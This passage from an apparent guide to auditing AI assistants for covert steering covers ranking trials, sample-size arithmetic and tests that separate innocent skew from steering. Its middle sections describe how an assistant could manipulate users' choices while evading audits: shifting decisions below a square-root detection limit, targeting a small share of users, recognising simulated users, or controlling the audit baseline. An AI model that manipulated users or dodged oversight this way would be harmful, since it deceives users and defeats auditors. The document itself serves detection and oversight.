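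After three ordinary days, the researchers moved hostile posts much further down the feed for one treated group and added hostile posts near the top for another, in both cases for a week. Each treated group had its own control group. The day after the trial, the researchers asked participants to rate the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
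|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | -91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | -2.48 degrees | -4.79 to -0.17 |

Both effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero. Adding a few posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them, perhaps because the researchers drew the additions from the highest-scoring posts available. Most participants (74.2%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

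*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the rankings reduced a measure of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The reduction in hostility was one of three significant results among ten preregistered outcomes. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. One ranking filled up to 15% of the feed with news from reputable sources, but the researchers found no significant effect on its users' knowledge of the news.

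The Facebook trial by Nyhan and colleagues found no such change in hostility. The trial was probably sensitive enough, since the researchers calculated that it could have detected an effect of 0.019 standard deviations. The results more likely differ because Facebook demoted everything from like-minded sources, including posts unrelated to politics, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts with hostile content. If so, an auditor of assistants will learn more from the claims in the documents than from which sites published them.

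The trial closest to a test of an AI assistant used a browser extension to hide Google's AI Overviews. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned to compare people whose overviews were hidden with ordinary Google users. ProMarket reports that they observed users for two weeks, and PPC Land reports that there were 1,065 users. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change. This is good evidence that overviews reduce how many other pages people read, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's decisions.

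*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that a browser extension can rewrite text as well as reorder posts. But an extension can't change what an assistant reads on its provider's servers. A possible workaround is to hide the assistant's answer from both groups and show them summaries written by a separate model. One group would see a summary of the documents the assistant cited, and the other would see a summary of the alternative selection. This would measure the influence of the citations but not of the assistant's own wording. It would also fail for agents such as Dots, which don't work in the user's browser.

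### Switching an algorithm on and off

Some platforms offer a setting that researchers can use instead. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, each against people who kept their old setting.

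| Outcome, change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | -1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | -0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. If switching the algorithm off had undone its effects, the last column would show the same changes as the middle one, with the signs reversed.

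Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and would keep seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

This could explain why the 2020 trials found so little, since they took something away from people who had used Facebook for years. But Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against that explanation.

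An audit that tests existing users may wrongly clear an assistant. Suppose an assistant has recommended one mattress maker for a year. Users may now trust the brand or receive its newsletter. Replacing the assistant's selection for a week might change nothing, even though the assistant created the preference. Trials on new users avoid this problem.

### Mixing two rankings in one list

Search companies often compare two rankings by interleaving, which means mixing them in a single list and counting which one's results people click. In a common version, the rankings take turns adding their highest document that isn't already in the list. A coin toss before each round decides which goes first, so each gets the first pick equally often on average. Suppose the assistant's ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1 and the alternative is B1, A1, B2, A2, where the letters show which mattress each document favours.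 The assistant's ranking wins the first toss, so it adds A1 and the alternative adds B1. The alternative wins the second toss and adds B2, because A1 is already in the list, and the assistant's ranking then adds A2. The user sees A1, B1, B2, A2. Clicks on A1 and A2 count for the assistant's ranking, and clicks on B1 and B2 count for the alternative.

Interleaving needs far fewer users than a trial with separate groups. Some people click much more than others, but each person sees results from both rankings, so these differences largely cancel out.

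Mixing two rankings into one list is much less useful for measuring influence on decisions. When a user reads the mixed list and buys one mattress, the auditor can't credit the purchase to either ranking. Users also never see the assistant's selection on its own. And a ranking that favours A could win only because A's documents have better headlines.

Interleaving can help separate the assistant's influence on reading from the user's own taste. If people open documents for A and B equally often when the list mixes them evenly, but open mostly those for A under the assistant's own ranking, taste is unlikely to explain the difference. The method suits lists of links and product carousels but not written answers, because a paragraph that draws on both selections is a new answer rather than a mixture of two.

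### What a trial can miss

Short trials can't measure effects that build up slowly. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people one day after a week of treatment. Nyhan and colleagues note that their design could not capture the effects of years on Facebook. The trial by Stray and colleagues lasted six months, which is still short compared with how long someone may use the same assistant.

Users also influence one another. Suppose a couple have separate accounts, one in each group of the trial. If they buy a mattress together, both groups record the same purchase, and the comparison does not show the assistant's influence. Iyer reports a similar problem in the chronological-feed trial, where participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Assigning each household or town to a single group reduces the problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

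If ranking changes for everyone, the people who write the content may change what they write. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would post more constructively if platforms rewarded it, but a trial on a small share of users can't test this. Sellers might likewise rewrite their pages to suit an assistant's new selection rule.

Researchers can't see much of what matters. Stray and colleagues could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. If half of someone's questions to an assistant come from a phone, an extension on their laptop may reveal only about half of the assistant's influence. People may also read about a mattress at home and buy it in a shop, so the auditor has to rely on receipts or memory. In the chronological-feed trial, users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and, by Iyer's account, more on TikTok and YouTube. The researchers were therefore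 comparing different mixtures of media as well as different orders of posts.

Volunteers may not be typical users. On one of the two survey panels that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening and 1,155 enrolled. Many dropped out because they had the wrong device, but people who let a stranger's software read their feed may also be more trusting than most.

### Consent and deliberate skew

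Academic trials require consent, but a full explanation can bias the result. Someone who knows that the next five documents all favour A will read them differently. Piccardi and colleagues told participants only the essentials of the study's purpose, got approval from their university's ethics board, and let people leave at any time. An auditor of assistants could tell users that the selection may change without saying how, then explain everything and let them reconsider, as Salvi and colleagues did with their book buyers.

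Even when users consent, researchers still have to decide how much harm a trial may do. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it because earlier research had linked such exposure to polarisation. They also had a rule, modelled on clinical trials, for stopping early if measures of users' welfare changed far more than expected. Because they only reduced exposure, they couldn't learn what an increase would do, and they acknowledge that it might have a larger effect.

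Piccardi and colleagues increased exposure to hostile posts, and this did some harm. The extra posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and during the week participants rated their anger about 5 points higher and their sadness about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards, so the harm was probably minor and brief. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with their argument that the trial added no risk because platforms already rearrange people's feeds and the posts were already on X.

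An auditor who suspects an assistant of steering can usually run a trial without adding any skew, because the assistant's usual selection would already be skewed if the suspicion is right. The control group gets that usual selection, and the treated group gets a more balanced one. This is still ethically difficult, because the auditor watches the control group make decisions under an influence that may be harming them. If people are buying a mattress with a free return period, explaining the trial fully before the period ends is probably enough. If they are choosing a pension plan that they can't easily leave, the auditor should ask which plan they intend to choose, and explain the trial before they sign anything.

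## How much influence an audit can miss

A clean audit result means little unless readers know how small a skew the audit could have detected. *CleanScore* (2026) presents a method for checking whether language models have already seen the questions in a public test, and measures what the method can detect by planting unfair advantages of known size in real results. With 100 source questions, the method never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less and detected one of 20 points only 4% of the time, so a pass would have been almost meaningless.

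An auditor can work out the smallest detectable skew before collecting any data.

### How many documents it takes

Suppose a fair selection would favour A in a share p of documents, and the auditor looks at n documents that the assistant chose independently of one another. By chance alone, the observed share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 785 documents and a fair share of 50%, that is 1.8 percentage points.

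To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor reports skew only when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from p. With 785 documents, this means below 46.5% or above 53.5%. For 80% power, the assistant's true share has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold, so that four in five samples land on the far side of it. The smallest detectable shift d is therefore 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

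n = 7.85 × p(1 − p)/d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. If every document scores 1 or -1, a five-point shift in the share moves the average evidence score by 0.1. The table starts from a fair share of 50%.

| Shift in share | Skew in evidence score | Documents needed | Needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.4 | 49 | 98 |
| 10 points | 0.2 | 196 | 392 |
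| 5 points | 0.1 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 0.04 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | 19,600 | 39,200 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of documents needed. The last column is for an auditor who compares two profiles, or two groups of people, instead of one share with a known baseline. Both shares are then noisy, so each group has to be twice as large and the whole audit four times as large. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the calculation for groups of unequal size. The best split is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, but it often needs only a slightly smaller sample than an equal split, about 6% smaller for shares near 50% and 90%.

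The same arithmetic applies to trials on people. A trial with 500 users in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. The assistant in the earlier example showed 1,000 people only documents for A and changed 3% of their decisions. Two of its answers would be enough to show that it wasn't choosing at random from an evenly split pool, because ten documents out of ten for A would be very unlikely by chance. Detecting the change in decisions would take about 4,360 people in each group.

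Labelling errors increase the number of documents an audit needs. If a language model judges which side each document supports and gets one in ten wrong, equally often in both directions, a five-point shift looks like a four-point one. The auditor then needs about 1,230 documents instead of 785.

### When documents come in groups

The formula, like Cen and Shah's test, assumes that documents are independent, but documents in the same answer usually resemble each other. If each answer has m documents and any two of them have correlation ρ, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

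With five sources per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. This raises the required sample from 785 documents to about 1,730, or 345 answers. An auditor who collected 785 documents and ignored the correlation would report skew in about 19% of fair assistants instead of 5%.

Longer answers don't help much, so it is better to ask more questions. With ten sources per answer, the auditor still needs about 290 answers, and no number of sources per answer would bring this below 236.

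Answers can also resemble each other because they respond to the same question. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study from another field, tested whether code quality affects how much work an AI system does to review the code. Three models reviewed the same proposed changes. When the researchers treated every review in their pilot data as independent, the effect looked significant (p = 0.044). When they accounted for some changes being hard for any model to review, the p-value rose to 0.19, and when they grouped the changes by project, it rose to 0.25. An auditor who asks three assistants the same mattress question has the same problem, since all three may find the same press release.

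*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) offers a rule, based on a pilot study, for how many times to repeat each question. To tell questions apart reliably, the number of repetitions should be four times the variance among repeated answers to one question, divided by the variance between questions. In a set of 250 questions about brands, the questions differed so much that one or two runs of each were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, even five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. The rule is about telling questions apart, not detecting skew, but it helps an auditor decide whether to spend a budget on more questions or more repetitions.

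Żatuchin also simulated an audit that puts one question to one model under two conditions. The simulated difference was large by the usual conventions, with one condition expected to produce the higher count in about 74% of comparisons. With five runs per condition, the test detected the difference 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition. Several of the brand studies that Żatuchin reanalysed had used only five runs. The paper warrants some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and a corrected version withdrew recommendations that were based on synthetic data.

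### What published audits could have detected

Few audits of search or recommendation include a power analysis. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) includes one for its audit of which harmless advertisements Google and Facebook wrongly blocked as political before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers simulated thousands of possible audits and chose a design with about 240 advertisements for each main analysis, aiming to detect differences of at least five percentage points.

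Such a small sample was reasonable for detecting such a small difference only because they expected the platforms to publish almost everything, and p(1 − p) is tiny when p is near 100%. If the platforms had published about half of the advertisements, two groups of 120 could have detected only differences of about 18 points or more. Auditors of assistants will more often measure rates near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest and detecting a given difference takes the largest sample.

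In an audit by Matias and colleagues, volunteers placed 477 advertisements. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, and Google blocked none of 239. A platform that wrongly blocked 1.2% of such advertisements would still block none of 239 about one time in twenty. The researchers found no evidence of political bias in Facebook's mistakes, but seven of the ten blocked advertisements could have passed for left-leaning and three for right-leaning. If there were about 119 of each kind, the blocking rates differed by 3.4 percentage points, and the smallest difference the audit could detect was about 7 points. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced a significant result.

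Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendation or Discrimination?*, did a power analysis for retrieval. They tested whether a visual search engine for clothes, given a photograph of a dress, returned dresses on models with the same skin tone. In their simulations, a catalogue of about 400 to 600 items gave 80% power to detect a skin tone appearing 20% less often than it should, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulations drew the results for each query independently, so auditing a real system whose results resemble each other would require a larger catalogue.

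Detecting overrepresentation of a rare group takes much more data. In a catalogue of 1,812 dresses, only 30 showed models with the second-darkest skin tone. Searches starting from those 30 returned that skin tone at about twice its share of the catalogue, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the full catalogue of 51,740 images, 1,963 of which showed that skin tone, the overrepresentation was 2.79-fold and clearly significant. With the larger catalogue, a 10% overrepresentation of another skin tone was also significant. Almost any difference is statistically significant with enough data, so the auditor has to decide whether it matters.

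In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, simulated users with the same persona behaved alike, so the researchers resampled whole personas instead of single accounts to calculate the uncertainty of their feed comparisons. With 20 accounts per condition, the smallest detectable difference within one persona is about 0.9 times the standard deviation between accounts, which most people would call a very large effect.

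When an audit's design is too complicated for a formula, the auditor can test it with a planted skew, as *CleanScore* did. For an assistant, this would mean replacing a few documents for B with documents for A in recorded answers, then counting how often the test detects the change. This method keeps the real noise and the real resemblance between documents.

### Testing many topics

Testing many topics adds false alarms, just as testing many pairs of profiles does. The simplest remedy is again to divide the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). Each test then requires stronger evidence and therefore a larger sample.

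| Topics tested | False-alarm rate per topic | Documents per topic for a five-point shift | Documents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 785 | 785 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1,490 | 29,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,870 | 187,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2,400 | 2.4 million |

The number of documents needed per topic rises slowly as an auditor tests more topics, but the total soon becomes burdensome. An auditor who corrected for testing 100 topics but still collected only 785 documents on each would detect a five-point shift on any one topic just 25% of the time.

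Whether an auditor should pool all topics depends on the kind of influence they suspect. If the assistant leans the same way on every topic, for example towards its provider's products, pooling needs far fewer documents, and 785 in total are enough. But if it steers on only one topic in 100, pooling dilutes a five-point shift to a twentieth of a point, and the auditor would need 7.85 million documents.

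Khaziev and colleagues point out that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when there are many tests and a false alarm only leads to a manual check. They suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. An auditor might accept a rate of 10% on a first pass and then retest only the flagged topics with fresh data.

### Testing over time

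Repeated checks also add false alarms. If an auditor tests a fair assistant ten times, each time with new data and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. If the auditor instead tests one growing dataset ten times, the chance is about 19%. An auditor who stops at the first significant result makes much the same mistake as an assistant that stops reading once A is ahead. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance or divide the 5% among the planned checks.

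Testing only once can also miss intermittent influence. If a provider steers one week in ten, a one-day audit will miss it nine times out of ten. An assistant can also change between checks for innocent reasons, since providers can alter the systems that run a model without changing its version number. Żatuchin recommends comparing the first half of the data with the second half before combining them.

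Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, designed a test for behaviour over time. They object that tests like Cen and Shah's treat feeds as independent, so a platform could comply only on the day of the test. In their model, the kind of item a user sees next depends on the kind they are seeing now. For an assistant, the kinds might be reviews for A, reviews for B and advertisements. The auditor estimates how often each kind follows each other kind, in the platform's feed and in a reference feed that serves only the user's interests. For each user, the auditor finds the kind of item after which the two feeds differ most, then averages these largest differences over all users.

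The test uses two thresholds. The platform should pass if the average difference is at most ε₁ and fail if it is at least ε₂, and the test promises nothing about differences in between. For a simplified problem in which items don't depend on earlier ones, the number of items needed from each feed of each user is of the order of

√(k/(ε₂⁴δU)) + kε₁²/ε₂⁴ + kε₁/ε₂² + k^(2/3)/(Uε₂^(4/3))

where k is the number of kinds of item, U the number of users and δ the accepted chance of a wrong answer. The result holds only if ε₁ is sufficiently small compared with ε₂. The paper leaves out a constant multiplier, so the expression shows how the requirement grows rather than how many items to collect.

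If the auditor tolerates no difference (ε₁ = 0), the two middle terms vanish. Halving ε₂ then quadruples the first term, just as halving d quadruples the sample in the simpler formula, while quadrupling the number of users halves that term. If the auditor tolerates some difference, the middle terms remain, and adding users doesn't shrink them.

When items depend on earlier ones, the auditor has to wait until even the rarest kind of item has appeared often enough in both feeds of every user. If advertisements make up 1% of what a user sees and the test needs 50 of them, the auditor has to record about 5,000 items for that user, or 1,000 answers with five documents each. The auditor also has to run a separate test for each kind of item, which makes each test stricter. Finally, the auditor has to assume that the platform's behaviour stays the same throughout, but many assistants change several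 times before one person asks them 1,000 questions.

Huleihel and Refael show that the same method works for pairs of matched users, which removes the need for a reference feed. They hadn't yet tested it on real content, and they left for later a version that can give a result as the data arrive.

### The square-root limit

The formula also gives the number of decisions an assistant could change without much risk of detection. Suppose half of people would choose A without any influence, and an auditor observes n decisions. The smallest shift the auditor can detect is a 1.4/√n share of the decisions, or 1.4√n decisions.

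| Decisions observed | Smallest detectable shift | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 1,400 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.014 points | 14,000 |

With a hundred times as much data, an audit can detect a share of changed decisions one tenth as large, but the number of changed decisions it can miss grows tenfold. These figures assume 80% power, so an audit still misses a shift at the detectable limit one time in five. It misses a shift 30% below that limit half the time, and a shift 50% below it about 71% of the time.

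The limit depends on how many decisions the auditor observes. If an assistant influences ten million decisions and the auditor sees a random 10,000 of them, the detectable shift is still 1.4 points, which is 140,000 of the ten million decisions. A provider that sees every decision could detect much smaller effects in its own data than any outsider.

Covert communication, in which a sender tries to transmit a message without anyone noticing the transmission, has a similar limit. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a prisoner with a phone and a guard who will take it away if he detects any signal, whatever it says. The prisoner therefore has to hide the signal in the background noise. Under the square-root law, he can send at most a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel.

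*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact constant for one kind of noise. If the guard and the receiver have equally noisy equipment and the sender accepts a small risk of detection (0.01 on the paper's scale), the limit is about 144 bits in a million uses.

The two limits have the same cause. Each transmission or decision gives the guard or the auditor a little evidence, and that evidence grows with the square of what the sender gains from that transmission or decision. If the sender halves the gain per use, the evidence per use falls to a quarter, so the sender can continue four times as long and gain twice as much in total.

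In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the guard first subtracts every part of the signal that he can predict, so only the remaining noise hides the message. An auditor can similarly adjust for the wording of the question. If wording predicts three quarters of the variation in which product people choose, this adjustment halves the limit, from 1.4√n decisions to 0.7√n.

The analogy holds when decisions are independent, every decision is shifted by the same small amount, and the auditor knows exactly what an honest assistant would produce. Sheikholeslami, Bash and colleagues (2016) list exceptions to the law in *Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels*, and some have counterparts in audits. Covert communication is impossible if every signal available to the sender can produce something that silence never would. Likewise, if an assistant can steer people only by citing a shop that an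 honest assistant would never cite, one citation exposes it.

Other exceptions favour the sender. The law holds only if no mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like silence. Suppose an assistant steers half of its users to A and the other half to B, according to a secret rule. Half of all users still buy A, as they would have without steering, so an auditor who only counts purchases will find nothing, even in a million decisions. To detect the steering, the auditor has to look at the same user more than once.

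### Influence aimed at a few people

An assistant might also steer a small share of its users completely. Suppose it shows 1% of users only documents for A, and for everyone else draws five documents at random from an evenly split pool. The other users' answers then favour A half the time, so 50.5% of all answers favour A. Detecting that shift of half a percentage point takes about 78,500 answers from different users. With a million users, 10,000 would be getting completely one-sided answers.

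An auditor can find this kind of steering with far fewer answers by asking several questions from each user. With 298 simulated users and 15 questions from each, the chance that at least one user belongs to the steered 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁸, or 95%. All 15 answers to that user will favour A. A fair assistant would favour A in all 15 answers to any one user with a probability of 1 in 32,768, so the chance of this happening to any of the 298 is 0.9%. This audit takes 4,470 answers, and it has higher power and fewer false alarms than the audit with 78,500.

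| Share of users steered | Single answers, averaged | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78,500 | 298 users × 15 = 4,470 |
| 0.1% | 7.85 million | 2,995 users × 19 = 56,905 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions and can be badly wrong if they fail. The first is that steering is complete. If steered users get answers favouring A only 90% of the time, few of them will get 15 in a row, and the chance of catching at least one steered user falls from 95% to 46%. Asking 30 questions and flagging anyone who gets at least 26 answers for A raises the chance to 92%, still with under 1% false alarms, but doubles the number of questions.

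The auditor also has to know how often a fair answer favours A. If A is the better mattress and 70% of fair answers favour it, the audit with 15 questions will flag at least one user of a fair assistant 76% of the time. Fair answers also have to be independent of each other. An assistant that remembers its first answer and repeats it will look as if it is steering, so the auditor should ask different questions and turn the memory off where possible. But the audit would then miss any steering that relies on memory.

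Finally, each simulated user must have the same 1% chance of being a target as a real user. If the assistant aims at people who have recently inherited money and none of the 298 profiles mentions an inheritance, the audit will find nothing. It will also fail if the assistant recognises simulated users. An auditor who finds a suspicious profile can check it with only 15 more questions.

Tests that average over users are poorly suited to this problem, because when an assistant steers 1% of users, the average is only a hundredth of the difference those users experience. Huleihel and Refael chose an average partly because fake accounts could distort the results of a test based on the most affected user, and such a test might raise too many false alarms. They say their techniques would also work for the most affected user, which is the version an auditor would want here.

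### What more data can't fix

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the honest share exactly. In practice it depends on which pool and baseline the auditor chose, and those choices can easily move it by a few points. If the assistant can't reach 6% of the pool and nobody has read those documents, that alone makes the share uncertain by three points in each direction.

Suppose the auditor knows only that an honest assistant would favour A between 47% and 53% of the time. A measured share of 52% could then reflect a five-point skew or no skew. Collecting a million more documents would make the 52% figure more precise, but wouldn't help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

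The auditor can still establish skew if the share is clearly above 53%. The formula from Singh and colleagues includes a tolerated difference, and the sample depends on how far the true difference exceeds it. Using the uncertainty as the tolerance gives these figures:

| True share for A | Documents needed if the honest share is exactly 50% | Documents needed if it is between 47% and 53% |
|---|---|---|
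| 60% | 196 | 400 |
| 55% | 785 | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1,230 | 19,600 |
| 53.5% | 1,600 | 78,500 |
| 53% | 2,180 | No number is enough |

The square-root limit doesn't hold when the auditor is unsure of the baseline. An assistant that stays within the three points can shift 300 decisions in 10,000 or 30,000 in a million, compared with 140 and 1,400 when the auditor knows the baseline. The same is true in covert communication. Yan and colleagues report that when a jammer varies the strength of its noise, so that the guard doesn't know how much to expect, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n. Ahmadi and colleagues note that something similar may be possible when the sender can shape what counts as normal behaviour. A provider that supplies the baseline for its own audit has that control.

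An audit may miss more than three points of influence. In Damião and colleagues' audit of election searches, two of the baselines for Google differed by 15 points, so a result ten points above one could be five points below the other.

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem because the auditor can measure what people in the control group choose under the alternative selection, and more users make that measurement more precise. But the auditor still has to choose the alternative. If one reasonable alternative leads 49% of people to buy A and another leads 52%, a trial with either one can't settle whether an assistant that leads 52% to buy A is skewed.

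Uncertainty about the honest share also limits what a provider can prove in its own defence. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies auditing their own systems may prefer to reverse the test, so that they must show fairness instead of failing to find unfairness. If the honest share is exactly 50% and the assistant has no skew, about 860 documents give an 80% chance of showing that any skew is below five points. If the assistant has a two-point skew, the same chance requires about 1,720 documents. When the honest share is uncertain by three points, no number of documents can show that the skew is below three points.

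## Deciding whether a measured skew is steering

If an audit finds that an assistant favours mattress A by more than chance or any reasonable baseline can explain, the auditor has established skew. To call it steering, the auditor also has to show that an undisclosed aim produced it. Counting more documents won't show that, so it is better to test the innocent explanations one at a time and see how much of the skew they leave unexplained.

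### Testing the innocent explanations

The table lists six common explanations for a skew. The auditor tests each one by changing or comparing something and checking whether the skew behaves as the explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven evidence: more documents favour A | Supply mirrored documents, equal in number and strength | The skew disappears |
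| Source quality: A's documents are more careful | Have people rate the documents with the product names removed, then compare documents with equal ratings | The skew disappears among equally good documents |
| Popularity: A's pages have more links and readers | Rank the same pool by popularity alone | The simple ranking has about the same skew |
| Licensing: the assistant can open only some publishers' pages | Find subjects on which those publishers take the other side | The skew reverses with the publishers' opinions |
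| Personalisation: the assistant has stored notes about the user | Ask from a new account with no memory | The skew disappears |
| Learned source preferences: the model favours certain names | Hide the sources' names, or swap them | The skew disappears, or follows the names |

Skew often has several causes at once. Suppose the assistant's skew towards A is 0.5. It falls to 0.3 when the auditor supplies mirrored documents, and to 0.1 when the auditor also removes the publishers' names. Most of the skew then has an ordinary explanation. The remaining 0.1 could be steering, or it could have an innocent cause that the auditor hasn't thought of.

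Even a correct explanation of the skew may not rule out steering. If a provider pays certain publishers for access and those publishers prefer A, the licences explain the skew, but the provider may have chosen those publishers because they praise its products. Similarly, a provider could rank by popularity because it knows this favours A. These tests identify the mechanism, but the auditor still has to find out why the provider adopted it.

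### Hiding and swapping the sources

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) is a good model for the last test in the table. It tested whether twelve language models from six providers prefer information from particular sources. In controlled experiments, the researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time, but several models had strong and consistent favourites. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

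Some of the preferences were sensible. When the models recommended seminar readings, they chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% of the time if it was computer vision, and a good librarian would make a similar distinction. The preferences about follower counts made less sense, since some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred sources with fewer.

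The researchers then used real news. They collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each event. A model had to choose one article of the three, under six conditions:

- With the source hidden, the model saw only the titles and text.
- With the source shown, it also saw which outlet had published each article.
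- In three swapped-source conditions, the researchers exchanged the outlets' names between two of the political groups and left the articles alone.
- In the last condition, they showed the sources and told the model not to favour any outlet.

Comparing a model's choices with sources hidden and with sources shown measures the effect of the source names. Swapping the names shows whether the choices follow the names or the articles. The names strongly affected most of the larger models, which preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets and still chose articles with a right-leaning perspective when they were labeled with one of those outlets. The content also had an effect, because the names added to an existing skew against right-leaning articles. An auditor who had seen only the ordinary condition might have concluded that the models were judging the articles' politics.

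Telling the models not to be biased had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist content. An auditor therefore can't treat a skew that persists after such an instruction as a sign of a hidden aim.

When models had strong preferences, they tended to rank sources in a similar order, even when the models came from competing companies. This helps an auditor, because rival providers are unlikely to share a secret aim. If only one company's assistant prefers a publisher, a cause specific to that company is more likely. Agreement between assistants doesn't rule out steering by a third party, though, because a seller could have written its pages to appeal to all of them.

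Khan and colleagues suggest that the agreement may come from overlapping training data, but they couldn't establish the cause. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Later training also matters, because two models built from the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences. A provider could therefore create a source preference on purpose, and the swapped-source test would not distinguish it from an accidental one.

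In the study, the preferences models stated when asked directly often differed from their choices in a realistic task, so auditors should test the task and not rely on asking. Models also recognised many outlets by their web addresses, so an auditor who hides a publisher's name has to hide its address as well. The twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and many were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the method works just as well on newer models.

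In a second case study, the researchers had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. Asking for a low price raised the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%, and asking for fast delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. Auditors could run a similar check. If B is cheaper and the user asks for the cheapest mattress, the selection should move towards B. If the assistant still shows mostly documents for A, a difference of opinion about what matters doesn't adequately explain the skew.

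### Swapping who gains

Steering usually benefits somebody, and the tests so far don't account for who that is. In a beneficiary test, the auditor changes only who benefits. One version of the documents describes mattress A as the product of the provider's business partner and mattress B as the product of an unrelated company. The other version swaps the owners. Everything else, including the test results, prices and complaints, stays with the same mattress.

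Suppose the skew towards A is s₁ when A belongs to the partner and s₂ when B does. The effect of the content is (s₁ + s₂)/2, because it favours the same mattress in both versions. The effect of the beneficiary is (s₁ − s₂)/2, because it changes sides with the owner. Here are some invented results for four subjects:

| Subject | Skew towards A, partner owns A | Skew towards A, partner owns B | Effect of content | Effect of beneficiary |
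|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Headphones | -0.1 | -0.5 | -0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hotels | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pension plans | 0.2 | -0.3 | -0.05 | 0.25 |

The headphones example shows why the swap is necessary. When the partner owned A, the assistant still showed more evidence for B, because the content favoured B strongly enough to outweigh the partner's advantage. An ordinary audit would therefore have reported a small skew against the partner.

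Using unrelated subjects makes the test much more convincing. A model may have learned something odd about mattress companies, but that wouldn't explain the same effect for hotels and pensions. If the owner made no difference, a test with four subjects would favour the partner in all of them one time in 16 by chance, and a test with ten would do so one time in 1,024. The average effect in the table is 0.2, so the two versions differ by 0.4 in evidence score. By the formula in the last section, an auditor needs about 98 independent documents from each version to detect this difference, and 392 if the effect is half as large.

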